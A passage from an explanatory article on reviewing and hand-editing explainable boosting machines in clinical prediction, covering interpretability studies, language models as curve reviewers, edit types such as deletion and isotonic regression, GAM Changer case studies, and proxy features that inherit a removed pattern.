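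The data scientists checked how they had built the outcome instead of settling for a plausible medical reason. They had started the 90-day period at admission instead of discharge, so a patient who spent 90 days in hospital could not count as readmitted. They corrected the period. If they had only deleted the feature, the outcome would have stayed wrong for those patients.

### How accurately people read the curves

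*An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study from the same Münster department, measured how well doctors understand an EBM. Twelve doctors watched a ten-minute video and were then given eight terms from a model of deaths in intensive care. Four terms were curves and four were heat maps, and two of each contradicted medical knowledge. The doctors judged whether statements about the terms were true, such as that a breathing rate of 35 carried a lower risk than one of 30.

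The doctors answered 83% of the 360 questions correctly. Guessing would give 50%, so if they guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew about two thirds of the answers. Yet their median rating of their own understanding was "certain", the second-highest of seven levels. Uneven bin widths, complicated shapes, weak effects and outlying values made the terms harder to read. The doctors also disagreed about which terms contradicted medical knowledge and which to exclude, so doctors who read a curve correctly may still disagree about what to do with it.

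People who work with data often miss misleading patterns too. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, planted errors in census data on income and watched eleven data scientists examine models trained on the data. Six had the curves of a GAM, and five had a black-box model with SHAP, which divides a prediction into contributions from each feature. For 10% of the people with high incomes, the researchers replaced the age with the mean, 38, imitating a common fault in clinical data. This produced a spike at 38, much like the dip at the mean blood-oxygen ratio in MIMIC-II. Only four of the eleven identified the problem, although the researchers asked directly about the relationship between age and income. Only one noticed that three categories of federal worker were the same group under different names.

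Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 data scientists and found that many trusted the tools too much. They were inclined to deploy a model even after noticing something suspicious, or when the researchers had manipulated the explanations until they made no sense. More experienced people were less inclined to do so. Few participants in the research could accurately describe what the graphs showed.

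The log-odds scale may be part of the difficulty, since it doesn't translate directly into percentage points. *Are logistic models really interpretable*, which includes a user study, concludes that, by one definition of interpretability, logistic models provide "limited and misleading explanations".

### Language models as reviewers

Each curve in an EBM is a short table of numbers, so a language model can process it. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4 the curves of a pneumonia EBM one at a time and prompted it to identify anything surprising. GPT-4 flagged negative albumin values, which are impossible, and a fall in risk at very high creatinine. It gave two alternative explanations for the fall, scarce data and more aggressive care, and a clinician rated this answer accurate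 and potentially useful.

The overall list of surprises was less reliable. It included the fall in risk as systolic blood pressure rises, although low blood pressure is a well-known danger sign. It left out asthma, chest pain and chronic lung disease, the three reversals that other researchers found in the same data. The paper gives only examples, so it can't show how often GPT-4 would find an artefact.

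One example also contains an error. When asked for the average risk of an 82-year-old, GPT-4 converted the age term's contribution of 0.29 directly into a probability of 57.2%. Lengerich and colleagues call this correct, but 0.29 is only one term of the sum. With a constant of −2.2 and the other terms at zero, the risk is about 13%.

Language models can also invent findings. When the researchers asked the older GPT-3.5 what was surprising in a pneumonia model without supplying any curves, it listed five surprises, with age ranges and explanations. GPT-4 replied that it had no graphs to interpret. Published papers describe the pneumonia patterns, so a language model could also answer correctly from the literature without using the curves.

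In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) took a model of survival on the Titanic and swapped the values for men and women. GPT-4's description followed the altered curve and called it counterintuitive. GPT-4 read 64 of 75 values correctly and found the largest jump in 27 of 31 curves, but it described 9 of 50 curves that changed direction as steadily rising or falling. Most of those nine did rise or fall almost steadily, but a reviewer looking for artefacts needs to know about small reversals.

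Liu and Yang (2026) ran a much larger test in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model. They trained eight models, including two EBMs, on data from a stroke trial. They then made 24 copies with one planted flaw each: a subgroup whose predicted risk was too low, a reversed risk factor or an implausible step. GPT-6 Astra could query each model for predictions but had no access to its curves. It audited every model three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, including every run on a flawed EBM.

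All three misses were on the model with the smallest planted reversal, which changed an effect of 0.29 in log-odds to −0.29. The asthma effect in the refitted pneumonia data was even smaller, at about −0.22, but a reviewer who can see the curve should find it more easily.

The search for flaws also produced many false or trivial reports. Of the 1,089 reports a program could check, 60% failed a test that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. Most of the failures described real but small steps, while 15% of all checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. EBMs drew the most reports, averaging 22.5 per run, because their curves consist of steps. At three minutes per report, clinicians would need over an hour to review an average EBM run.

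Runs on models with a planted flaw almost always listed that flaw first. But 21 of 24 runs on unaltered models also listed problems, and in 11 of those the first problem listed was not in the model, so a problem's position in the list doesn't show that it is real.

A script that Liu and Yang wrote to look for three kinds of flaw found all 24, and none of its reports failed the check. They gave the script a list of established risk factors, while GPT-6 Astra had to work without one. GPT-6 Astra's instructions also named the three kinds of flaw, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would find an unexpected kind.

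GPT-6 Astra was poor at identifying which surprising patterns were true of patients. Of the 601 unexpected relationships it found in the unaltered models, 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs. Liu and Yang recommend having a language model suggest possible problems and a program check them before a person reads them.

### A protocol for the review

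No study has tested a complete review procedure, but the evidence above supports the following one. It starts with the list of oddities from the first reading.

1. Write down the decision that the score will support and the grounds for removing a term. Treat "we think this is wrong" and "we don't understand this" as separate verdicts. For terms that nobody can interpret, make removal the default unless it lowers accuracy by more than a margin set in advance. This counters the tendency to trust obscure terms.
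2. Choose features that clinicians use, and allow three minutes per term, which makes about 80 terms a full half-day's work. Review all the terms from one variable together, because a single fact can affect them all, as the change in the clotting test did.
3. Show a histogram for each year beside every curve, along with the missing-value score. Give the effect in percentage points for a typical patient as well as in log-odds.
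4. Run a script that compares each curve with its expected direction and flags large steps. A language model can then look for problems that the script doesn't cover. Discard any report that the curve's values don't confirm, and show the rest to the reviewers only after they have read the curves themselves, so that they don't adopt its explanations.
5. Add a few altered curves to the set, such as a reversed risk factor or a spike at the mean, and tell the reviewers about them afterwards. The share they catch gives a rough idea of how many real problems they miss. Use some small alterations, because large ones will make the reviewers look better than they are.
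6. Have at least two clinicians mark each term "keep", "investigate" or "remove" before they discuss it. Simple percentage agreement overstates how consistent they are. If two reviewers each removed 18 of 85 terms at random and kept the rest, they would still agree on about 67% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa measures how far reviewers agree beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If reviewers agreed on 80% of terms and chance alone would produce agreement on about two-thirds, kappa would be only about 0.4. The team should investigate the terms on which reviewers differ. For every explanation, it should name the evidence that would support it and the person who will look for it. The term stays under "investigate" until that person reports back, however plausible the explanation sounds. The team should then build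 the final model directly from the list of decisions, to avoid discrepancies like the one in the Münster paper, where a figure shows the median haematocrit and the variability of carbon dioxide pressure as removed but the table of terms lists both as kept. The review should be repeated after any retraining, because nobody has approved the new curves.

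## Editing or deleting a component

A verdict of "remove" doesn't settle what should take the pattern's place. The model still needs a score for every value of every feature, so an editor who takes out one claim about risk always puts in another. The table lists the usual edits. Most of them are buttons in GAM Changer, a free editing program that Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) describe in *Interpretability, Then What?*

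| Edit | New scores | What the editor assumes | Whose predictions change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a term | Zero everywhere | The feature should have no effect | Everyone's |
| Scale a term | Old scores times a constant | The shape is right but the strength is wrong | Everyone's, most of all at the extremes |
| Flatten a range | One score for the whole range | Risk is constant there | Patients in the range |
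| Interpolate | A straight line between two bins | Both ends are right, and risk changes evenly between them | Patients between the ends |
| Force a rise | The nearest curve that never falls | Risk never falls as the value rises | Patients in and around each fall, some up and some down |
| Redraw | Any values or formula | The editor knows the shape | Patients wherever the two curves differ |
| Constrain in training | A new fit that never falls | Risk never falls as the value rises | Possibly everyone's |

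### Deleting a term

Deleting a term changes every patient's predicted risk, even though it sounds like the most neutral edit. Suppose 10% of patients have asthma and the asthma term adds −1.0 to their log-odds. Each term averages zero across patients, so this one must add about 0.11 for the other 90%. If the model's constant corresponds to a risk of 10% and a patient's other terms sum to zero, deleting the asthma term raises the predicted risk from about 4% to 10% for a patient with asthma and lowers it from about 11% to 10% for a patient without.

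| Edit | Risk with asthma | Risk without asthma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9% | 11.0% | 10.3% |
| Delete the whole term | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Set only the asthma score to zero | 10.0% | 11.0% | 10.9% |
| Give asthmatics the score of everyone else | 11.0% | 11.0% | 11.0% |

Deleting the term raises the asthmatics' predicted risk from 3.9% to 10.0%, which is still only average. It also lowers everyone else's predicted risk by a percentage point, although nothing was wrong with their predictions. The overall average falls from 10.3% to 10.0% because the conversion from log-odds to probability is nonlinear. Adding about 0.04 to the constant would restore the original average.

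Setting only the asthma score to zero leaves asthmatics a point below other patients, so part of the false protection remains. For an admission model, the edit in the last row is better because it removes the difference and leaves 90% of the predictions unchanged. The average prediction then exceeds the recorded death rate, as expected if that rate was low because of care that the model's users might withdraw.

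None of these edits makes the model predict a higher risk for asthmatics than for other patients, although doctors think their risk is higher. In the hypothetical hospital described earlier, 20% of asthmatics would die under ordinary care, so a prediction of 10% or 11% would still understate their risk by about half. Deleting the asthma component only stops the model from treating asthma as protective. Justifying a positive score for asthma would take evidence from outside the records, such as a trial.

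Deleting a term from a finished model leaves the other terms unchanged. If the developer instead removes the feature and retrains, the model can learn the same pattern through correlated features.

### Flattening and interpolating

An editor who flattens a range can set the new score to that of the bin at its left or right end, or to the average over the patients in the range. If a curve dips, using the score from the higher end raises the scores of patients in the dip and lowers nobody's, while using the average raises some and lowers others. Flattening also erases any real differences within the range, as the repair of the heart rate curve may have done. It can't repair a dip at an imputed mean, because patients with and without a reading share that bin.

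Interpolation replaces everything between two points $a$ and $b$ with a straight line:

$$g(x) = f(a) + \frac{x-a}{b-a}\,\bigl(f(b)-f(a)\bigr)$$

Suppose the old risk curve $f$ is level from age 81 to 86 and jumps at 87. If the editor replaces it with a curve $g$ that interpolates linearly from 81 to 87, an 84-year-old gets half of the rise and an 86-year-old gets five sixths of it. Nobody's predicted risk falls, and patients aged 87 and over keep their scores.

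Replacing the jump with a line makes sense if risk really rises gradually with age and the jump is an accident of the sample. It makes less sense if doctors treat patients over 85 less aggressively, which is one explanation Caruana and colleagues offered for the jump in the pneumonia model. In that case, the low risk for 84-year-olds was correct for the care they receive, and the line overstates their risk. The older patients would keep a high score that partly reflects poorer care.

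The two end bins alone determine the line, regardless of how many patients are in each bin. An editor should therefore choose end bins with many patients and narrow error bars.

### Forcing a curve to rise

Sometimes the only firm knowledge about a curve is its direction. Regulations may require a fixed direction in some financial models, as Wang, Kale and colleagues (2021) note in *GAM Changer*, a paper on an early version of the program. The usual tool is isotonic regression, which finds the rising curve closest to the old one:

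$$\min_{g_1 \le g_2 \le \dots \le g_K} \; \sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k\,(g_k - f_k)^2$$

Bin $k$ has old score $f_k$, new score $g_k$ and $n_k$ patients. The program computes the new scores directly, working from left to right. When a bin has a lower score than the one before it, the program merges the two and gives both their average score, weighted by the number of patients in each. If the merged score is lower than the score of the preceding bin, it merges again.

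In the example below, the third bin is lower than the second, so the program pools them into a weighted average, $(100 \times 0.5 + 300 \times 0.3)/400 = 0.35$.

| Bin | Patients | Old score | Isotonic regression | Flattening the fall upwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 300 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The edit raises the score slightly for 300 patients and lowers it by three times as much for 100, so the average score over all patients stays the same and the term remains centred. With a constant of −2.2 and other terms at zero, the risk in the second bin falls from 15.4% to 13.6%.

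Isotonic regression is a good choice if the fall is noise, because the bins with more patients are then more reliable, but a poor one if treatment caused the fall. Suppose doctors start treating at the boundary between the second and third bins. The score of 0.5 is then right for untreated patients, and the model understates the underlying risk of the 300 treated patients. Isotonic regression gives the treated patients more weight because there are more of them, so it lowers the correct score. Flattening upwards, as in the last column, would be safer.

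### Editing commands in InterpretML

The InterpretML package has commands for several of these edits. Its tutorial *Interpretable Classification* trains an EBM on census data to predict who has a high income, then applies `monotonize` to the feature "Age" with the setting "increasing", which prevents the age curve from falling. Since many people's income drops when they retire, the example shows how to write the command but not when to use it. It also shows how easily someone can impose a doubtful belief, because the edit takes one line of code and the editor doesn't have to give a reason.

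The command takes a feature and a direction, so it suits a curve that should rise over its whole length. GAM Changer can work on a selected part of a curve, which matters for features with U-shaped risk, such as body temperature. In either case, a rising curve doesn't guarantee rising predictions, because a heat map that includes the same feature can still lower the total for some patients.

Version 0.4.4 added two more commands, `scale` and `sweep`, which *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (Greenwell, Dahlmann and Dhoble, 2023) uses. `scale` multiplies a term by a constant, so a factor of 0.5 halves the term and a factor of zero sets it to zero. `sweep` then removes the zeroed terms from the model. The developer must adjust the intercept $\beta_0$ separately by hand. To interpolate or redraw a curve, the developer can write new numbers into the lookup table.

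Greenwell and colleagues used the commands to shorten a model that predicts how fast amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, progresses. Their data covered 1,822 patients and 369 features, and the EBM had 379 terms. They treated each term's score as a new feature and fitted a linear regression with the LASSO, a penalty that pushes weights to exactly zero. They didn't allow negative weights, which would have turned a curve upside down. Only 19 terms kept a weight above zero, with little change in prediction error. They chose the strength of the penalty using the same test patients they used to measure that error, so the error figure is somewhat optimistic, and they recommend checking the result on patients not used for any earlier step.

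A model with 19 terms is much quicker to review than one with 379, but this one may not be easier to understand. It keeps all ten interaction terms, which are shown as heat maps, but only nine of the 369 single-feature curves. One feature, "Onset.Delta", appears in all ten heat maps, but its own curve was removed. The clinicians in Münster had found heat maps the hardest to connect with anything they knew about patients.

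### Constraining the model in training

A developer can also set the direction of a feature's curve before fitting the model. For a rising curve, the boosting software accepts only trees whose output rises with that feature, so their sum also rises. Unlike isotonic regression on a finished curve, this method fits the rising curve directly to the outcomes, and all the other terms adjust to it.

That adjustment is also the weakness, because if the data contain a fall that the constrained feature can't express, trees on correlated features can fit the remaining error instead. The pattern then appears in those features, where nobody is looking for it. InterpretML supports such constraints, but its release notes on GitHub describe forcing the direction after fitting as "still suggested/preferred". The R version has the same option, which is off by default according to CRAN's *Package {ebm}*.

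A constraint also hides evidence. Someone who forces the pneumonia age curve to rise before fitting the model will never see that it falls after age 100, or ask why. It therefore makes sense to fit an unconstrained model first, read it, and then decide on constraints.

Hourani, Jakubowska and Małyszko (2026), in *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time*, constrained a black-box model that predicts kidney injury in intensive care within the next 24 hours. To prevent reversals caused by noise or missing values, they specified that higher creatinine, higher urea nitrogen and higher doses of drugs that raise blood pressure could never lower the predicted risk, and that more urine could never raise it. Constraints are one of the few ways to build such knowledge into a black box, because nobody can edit a curve in it afterwards.

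The model was trained on 51,833 stays and reached an AUC of 0.84 on later patients and 0.82 in hospitals from another region. Both AUCs are for the constrained model, so they don't show how the constraints affected performance. The creatinine constraint is more plausible here than in a model of deaths, where risk fell at very high creatinine levels, perhaps because of dialysis. Hourani and colleagues excluded patients already receiving kidney replacement therapy when they entered intensive care.

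### GAM Changer and the sepsis model

GAM Changer runs in a web browser and lets a physician edit a model without writing code. The user loads a trained model and a sample of patients, selects part of a curve and clicks on an edit. One panel shows the change in accuracy and AUC for all patients, for those in the selected range or for a subgroup such as women. Another compares the patients in the range with everyone else and lists the features on which they differ most. The program stores each edit with a timestamp and a message. The user can undo any edit and must confirm all of them before saving the model.

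A physician on Wang and colleagues' team used it on a model of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was built from the records of 26,564 children at a large hospital and had an AUC of 0.865. It had seven continuous features, such as temperature, and 83 that recorded whether words like "fever" or "fall" appeared in the stated reason for the visit. Breathing rate and blood pressure were measured as differences from the normal value for the child's age. The physician edited three curves during a video call with three other researchers.

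| Curve | Pattern | Edit | Physician's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Peak near 96°F (35.6°C) | Interpolate from 95 to 96.5°F | No physiological reason for a higher risk than at 95°F |
| Temperature | Dip at 103–104°F (39.4–40°C) | Flatten | Doctors may wait to see whether fever-reducing drugs work |
| Temperature | Small dips at 104–105.5°F | Force a rise | A very sick child could fall into a dip and miss care |
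| Breathing rate | Risk falls below −21 | Flatten | No physiological explanation |
| Breathing rate | Wiggles from 7 to 40 | Force a rise | Above the normal range, risk should only increase |
| Systolic blood pressure | Risk falls below −15 | Flatten at 0.38 | A false alarm is safer than a missed case |
| Systolic blood pressure | Wiggles from 60 to 80 | Interpolate | No physiological explanation |
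| Systolic blood pressure | Sudden rise above 95 | Leave | Probably faulty readings, and a false alarm is safer |

The choice of editing tool could matter as much as the decision to edit. For breathing rate, the physician considered a straight line from 7 to 40 but rejected it. The curve has a plateau between 8 and 28, a range common in children with bronchiolitis or asthma, who are unlikely to need treatment for sepsis. A straight line would have erased the plateau and the useful distinction it provided, but isotonic regression preserved them.

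The same tool, isotonic regression, was a less obvious choice for the dips at high temperatures. The physician called it "deeply safer" to take unpredictable behaviour out of a model, thinking of the death of a child whose temperature fell in a dip. But isotonic regression fills dips partly by lowering the peaks beside them, so it probably lowered the scores of some children with very high fevers. Raising only the dips would have met the physician's aim without lowering any child's score.

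Some of the edits affected few patients. In the sample of 5,000 children shown on the screen, 118 had a blood pressure 10 to 20 below normal, and only 19 had a lower one. The physician thought that most readings in the lowest group were errors but still wanted them to count as high risk. With so few children affected, the extra false alarms would be a small burden. Wang and colleagues note that false positives do more harm in prostate cancer screening, and they would edit a model for that purpose in the other direction.

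The lowest risk on the breathing curve is at about −5 instead of zero. The team accepted this because healthy adults breathe at the lower end of the official normal range. That explanation deserves more doubt than it got, because the patients were children and the feature was already adjusted for age. The reviewers in Münster had caught themselves making up similar explanations.

### A label that records treatment

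The outcome in the sepsis data is 1 if the child received treatment for sepsis and 0 if not. The model therefore predicts whether doctors at this hospital treated a child for sepsis. A child whose sepsis they missed counts as a 0, and a child they treated as a precaution counts as a 1. At one point, the paper wrongly describes the temperature scores as the risk of dying from sepsis.

This label may have created one of the dips. The physician suspected that doctors hold off when a child's temperature is 103–104°F, to see whether it comes down, and that treatment then starts too late for the model's time window. The records would show such a child as untreated. If the physician is right, lengthening the window would be the better repair because it would correct the outcome for every feature at once. The data scientists in Glasgow did something similar when a surprising curve led them to discover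 a mistake in how they had defined readmission.

The edits move the curves away from the doctors' past decisions and towards the physician's idea of the disease, so successful edits may make the model worse at predicting the label. An AUC on the same records therefore can't show whether the edits helped. A fair test would need another outcome, such as a diagnosis that independent doctors make from the full charts.

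The paper also does not show how the edited model performed on real patients. In 2022, Wang and colleagues wrote that a large hospital would adapt the model for use and that they planned to monitor it there long term. These plans are not evidence that the hospital used the model or that any child benefited.

### Repairing the pneumonia model

Wang and colleagues also made the repairs that the 2015 pneumonia paper had only suggested. A machine-learning researcher made the edits while a physician and two other researchers watched and discussed them. The model, trained on the same 14,199 patients, had an AUC of 0.853 before editing.

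The team began with the drop in risk after age 100. The physicians had no good evidence that these patients are safer and feared that a lower score could deprive them of care, so the team gave them the same score as slightly younger patients. The team then interpolated between ages 81 and 87 to smooth out the jump at 86. Wang and colleagues put this jump at 4.89% after converting it to a probability. If they mean percentage points, the jump for a patient with a 10% risk would have to be about 0.45 in log-odds, which is half the height of the entire age curve. The figure may instead come from converting the age term by itself, which makes the effect look larger than it is for most patients.

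Finally, the team removed the effect of asthma, so that asthmatics get an average score. Wang and colleagues call this edit conservative, since asthmatics should arguably score higher, and say further experiments are needed. They describe no edits to the terms for chest pain and chronic lung disease, which show the same reversal.

After the edit for patients over 100, accuracy fell by 0.0004, which corresponds to two of the 5,000 patients the program had loaded. The edit covered only 28 patients, and the model now wrongly predicted death for two survivors, or 7% of that group. The predicted risks of the other 26 may also have changed, but accuracy changes only when a prediction crosses the cut-off. The 5,000 patients also came from the training data, so the small drop is weak evidence about accuracy on new patients.

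Wang and colleagues acknowledge that overall measures respond weakly to edits of a few bins, and say the panel is meant to catch accidents, such as an edit that ruins the model or harms one group. The other panel, which compares patients' features, showed that the patients affected by this edit were disproportionately women, who live longer on average.

### Whose belief goes into the curve

Hand editing lets people build their existing beliefs into a model. Wang and colleagues heard this objection when they tested GAM Changer with seven data scientists, four from finance, two from healthcare and one from media. One participant warned that anyone could "just add whatever relationship they want" instead of letting the model learn from the data. Another thought retraining the model until it learned the expected patterns was more objective.

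The test shows how much the result depends on the editor. Participants edited a model that predicted whether people would repay a loan. It gave people with very little debt relative to their income a lower score than those with slightly more, and one of the suggested tasks was to raise that score. Five participants thought the low score made sense, because people with little debt may have little experience with loans. Two of the five raised it anyway. One wanted the curve to run in a single direction and expected other features to capture inexperience, while the other didn't want to punish people for having no debt. A third preferred to ask finance experts first. A fourth kept the trend and only smoothed the small bumps. The same curve would have led to several different models, and the data could not have shown which was right.

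The best reply to the objection is that people also make such choices without an editor, and the choices are then harder to see. One participant from healthcare dropped features whose curves looked wrong to medical experts. The participant who preferred retraining tried many settings and kept models that were accurate and showed the expected trends. Another used an automatic process to smooth curves and remove the effects of missing values. In finance, one reason for such changes was that American lenders must explain refusals to applicants, and the explanation will seem strange if the curve behind it is strange.

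A developer who retrains a model until the curve looks right imposes the same belief as one who redraws the curve, but leaves no record of how many models they discarded. However, each new model must still fit the outcomes, which can make a badly wrong belief harder to impose than with a hand-drawn curve, which can take any shape. Showing the effect on accuracy after each edit gives hand editing some of this protection, but very little where the edit affects few patients.

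A record of edits helps hold editors accountable only if someone else reads it. GAM Changer automatically writes an initial message describing each edit, but the editor has to add the reason. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the feedback and undo button may not stop people from overfitting the model, introducing bias or deliberately manipulating its predictions. They call for guidelines and for research on how to audit edits.

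On a seven-point scale, all the participants gave the program the top mark for being enjoyable, and they rated it 6.14 on average for ease of use. But they had volunteered through the message board of a GAM package, spent about an hour on a model outside medicine, and had a list of edits to try. The ratings show that people familiar with these models can use the program, but not whether their edits make models safer.

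### What edits cost when someone measures them

Two recent projects outside medicine compared an EBM before and after editing on held-out data, and their results differ.

| Model and measure | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake damage: accuracy | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Earthquake damage: AUC | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Earthquake damage: false positives, share of all sites | 6.9% | 12.2% |
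| Storm clouds: recall | 0.070 | 0.144 |
| Storm clouds: precision | 0.519 | 0.487 |

Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, modelled where the ground slid sideways in the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. Shallow groundwater makes sliding more likely, but the model lowered the predicted risk where the water was less than 0.7 metres deep. Only 21 training sites had water that shallow, and the ground had slid at two of them. Hsiao and colleagues suspect that these sites had a more stable type of soil, a difference the data didn't record.

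They redrew three curves. For groundwater and strength of shaking, they marked the parts of the old curve that agreed with physics and fitted an S-shaped function to them. This function can only rise or only fall, and it levels off at both ends. For distance to the nearest river, they drew a single step, because the ground is either close enough to a riverbank to slide towards it or it isn't. They also edited three heat maps. They built a replacement for each by adding the two features' new curves and rescaling the sum to the old range, then used the replacement only in cells where it differed from the old value by more than 40% of that range.

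Hsiao and colleagues say in their abstract that the edits reduced accuracy by 4–5%, but the AUC fell by 0.08, which is a large loss. On the test sites, the edits corrected 56 wrong predictions and made 109 correct ones wrong. One site lay 90 metres from a river and shook hard, but the ground there didn't slide. The original heat map for these two features contributed −3.7, and the model correctly predicted no landslide. Editing changed the contribution to +3.2, which led the model to predict one. They argue that the new prediction is at least wrong for a physically sensible reason.

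That argument would be stronger if using the model could make the old pattern fail, as it could with asthma, but predicting how the ground will behave doesn't change the soil. The old model therefore made better predictions for Christchurch. The edited model might do better in a city with different soil, but a test on sites from the same earthquake can't show whether it would.

Part of the loss may come from how they built the new heat maps. Purification is meant to keep each feature's own effect out of an EBM's heat maps, so a heat map made by adding two curves counts those effects twice in the prediction. This is a risk for clinical models too, because someone who edits a heat map to match each feature's expected direction will often repeat what the curves already contribute.

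Mitchell, Ver Hoef and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning*, looked in satellite images for overshooting tops, which are domes of cloud that strong updraughts push above the top of a thunderstorm. They had no labels for the domes, so they trained an EBM to find convection, the rising air that produces them, and then edited it to target the domes. They flattened a spike that gave dark areas a high score, after finding that it came from small low clouds and other dark regions. They also stretched the curve for cloud texture so that rough cloud counted for more, and lowered it so that slightly rough cloud counted against a detection.

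Recall doubled, and precision fell only a little. However, the edited model marked more than twice as many pixels, about 63,000 instead of 29,000. Lowering the cut-off for a detection would also have raised recall, so a fair comparison would set both models to mark the same number of pixels. The labels mark convection, so a perfect detector of overshooting tops would miss most of the labelled areas. Mitchell and colleagues therefore consider the scores a poor guide and rely partly on inspecting individual images. The sepsis model has the same problem, because its editors were also aiming at something the labels don't record.

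Mitchell and colleagues also found that the model got worse when they tuned the curves too finely. Editing can overfit just as training can, because a team that repeatedly adjusts a curve and checks the validation score is fitting the model to the validation patients by hand. Mitchell and colleagues recommend making a first round of edits using only the training data before looking at the validation data. They also advise against major changes prompted by a single example, and suggest checking each edit on many cases, including those where the model does best and worst.

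## When the pattern survives in other parts of the model

A developer who wants to remove the asthma pattern from a pneumonia model can set the asthma term to zero in the fitted model, or drop the asthma feature from the data and retrain. Both repairs remove the asthma curve, but retraining also refits the other terms and will use any remaining feature that helps make up for the missing one. A feature that can carry another feature's pattern in this way is called a proxy.

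### What a proxy inherits

In a linear model, a short calculation gives the size of the inherited effect. Let $A$ be 1 for patients with asthma and $Z$ be 1 for patients who use an inhaler, and suppose the full model is

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_A A + \beta_Z Z + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is an error unrelated to either feature. Asthma and inhaler use go together, so a straight line can partly predict one from the other:

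$$A = \delta_0 + \delta Z + r$$

Here $\delta$ is the slope of asthma on inhaler use, and $r$ is the part of asthma that inhaler use can't predict. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

$$y = (\beta_0 + \beta_A\delta_0) + (\beta_Z + \beta_A\delta)\,Z + (\beta_A r + \varepsilon)$$

The last bracket is uncorrelated with $Z$, so a model fitted without asthma will give inhaler use the weight $\beta_Z + \beta_A\delta$. This is the old weight on inhaler use, plus the old weight on asthma multiplied by the slope from regressing asthma on inhaler use. If the model has other features, the formula still holds when $\delta$ is the slope with those features held fixed.

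Suppose that asthma has a weight of −1.0 and inhaler use has a weight of 0, and that 80% of inhaler users have asthma but only 5% of other patients do. Because both features are yes-or-no, the slope of asthma on inhaler use is the difference between these shares, 0.75. Retraining without asthma therefore gives inhaler use a weight of −0.75. If a patient without an inhaler then has a predicted risk of 10%, an otherwise identical patient with one has a predicted risk of 5%.

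For a logistic model, the formula is only approximate, because the model fits average probabilities and the formula averages log-odds. If 10% of patients without asthma and 3.9% of asthmatics die, the death rate is 5.1% among inhaler users and 9.7% among everyone else. These rates differ by −0.68 in log-odds, slightly smaller in magnitude than the formula's −0.75.

Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing features and retraining would change some of the remaining graphs. They also list three ways the 1990s team could have repaired its neural network. One is to remove the asthma feature, but in the example this shifts most of the pattern to inhaler use. Another is to retrain without the asthmatic patients. This avoids the shift because the only inhaler users left in the data are people without asthma, who die at the usual rate. But it works only if the records identify every asthmatic,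 and the model then learns nothing from these patients about other risks. The third is to relabel every asthmatic as having died, which would push their predicted risk towards 100% and, as Caruana and colleagues concede, confuses care with death.

### Why editing in place can leak too

Zeroing the asthma term removes the whole pattern only if no other term contains part of it. EBM training tends to divide a shared effect among correlated features, so some of the asthma effect may be in the curves for other features before the edit.

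The pneumonia data have no feature for inhaler use, but they record wheezing, chronic lung disease and whether the patient came through the emergency room. The model could learn part of the pattern from any of these. Chronic lung disease, like asthma, lowers predicted risk in the 2015 model, and many patients may have both.

The term for the number of other diseases could cause an error in the opposite direction. Predicted risk rises slowly as this number goes from one to three. If asthma counts as one of the diseases, it slightly raises a patient's score through the count and lowers it through the asthma term. Zeroing the asthma term removes the decrease but leaves the small increase.

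The Münster review shows how easily terms closely related to deleted ones can stay in a model. The reviewers removed all five clotting-test terms, but for base excess they removed the curve for variability over three days and kept the one for variability over one day. They also removed two curves for minimum body temperature and kept the one for the median. These decisions may have been right, since the kept curves may have looked sensible, but Hegselmann and colleagues report no test of whether the rejected patterns still affected predictions through the remaining curves.

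### Checking the affected patients

The developer can check whether a repair worked by comparing the affected patients' average predicted risk before and after it. The table makes this comparison for 10,000 invented patients, of whom 1,000 use an inhaler. The shares with asthma are the same as above. The last two rows describe a model in which the inhaler term already held part of the pattern.

| Model | Asthmatics (1,250) | Inhaler users without asthma (200) | Everyone else (8,550) |
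|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma −1.0, inhaler 0 | 3.9% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Same model, asthma weight zeroed | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Asthma dropped, model retrained | 6.8% | 5.1% | 9.7% |
| Asthma −0.6, inhaler −0.4 | 4.6% | 6.9% | 10.0% |
| Same model, asthma weight zeroed | 8.0% | 6.9% | 10.0% |

Retraining closes only about half of the gap between asthmatics and everyone else. It also halves the predicted risk of the 200 inhaler users without asthma, whose predictions were correct before. This error does not show up in the AUC, because the retrained model accurately predicts the recorded death rate of inhaler users.

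For this check, the developer must keep the asthma flag in the evaluation data even if the model no longer uses it. Asthmatics may be younger than other patients, so the developer should compare their average risk with that of people of similar age and condition. To find likely proxies, the developer can train a second model to predict asthma from the remaining features and read its curves. Patients who have a proxy but not asthma should then get their own column, as in the table.

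The table supports Caruana's advice to train with the suspect feature and edit its term afterwards. The developer still has to retrain the model when one bin contains two kinds of patient, as with the filled-in blood-oxygen ratios. If the check shows that a proxy still holds part of the pattern, the developer can edit the proxy's term as well, but a proxy such as wheezing may also carry real information about the severity of the pneumonia.

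### Concurvity

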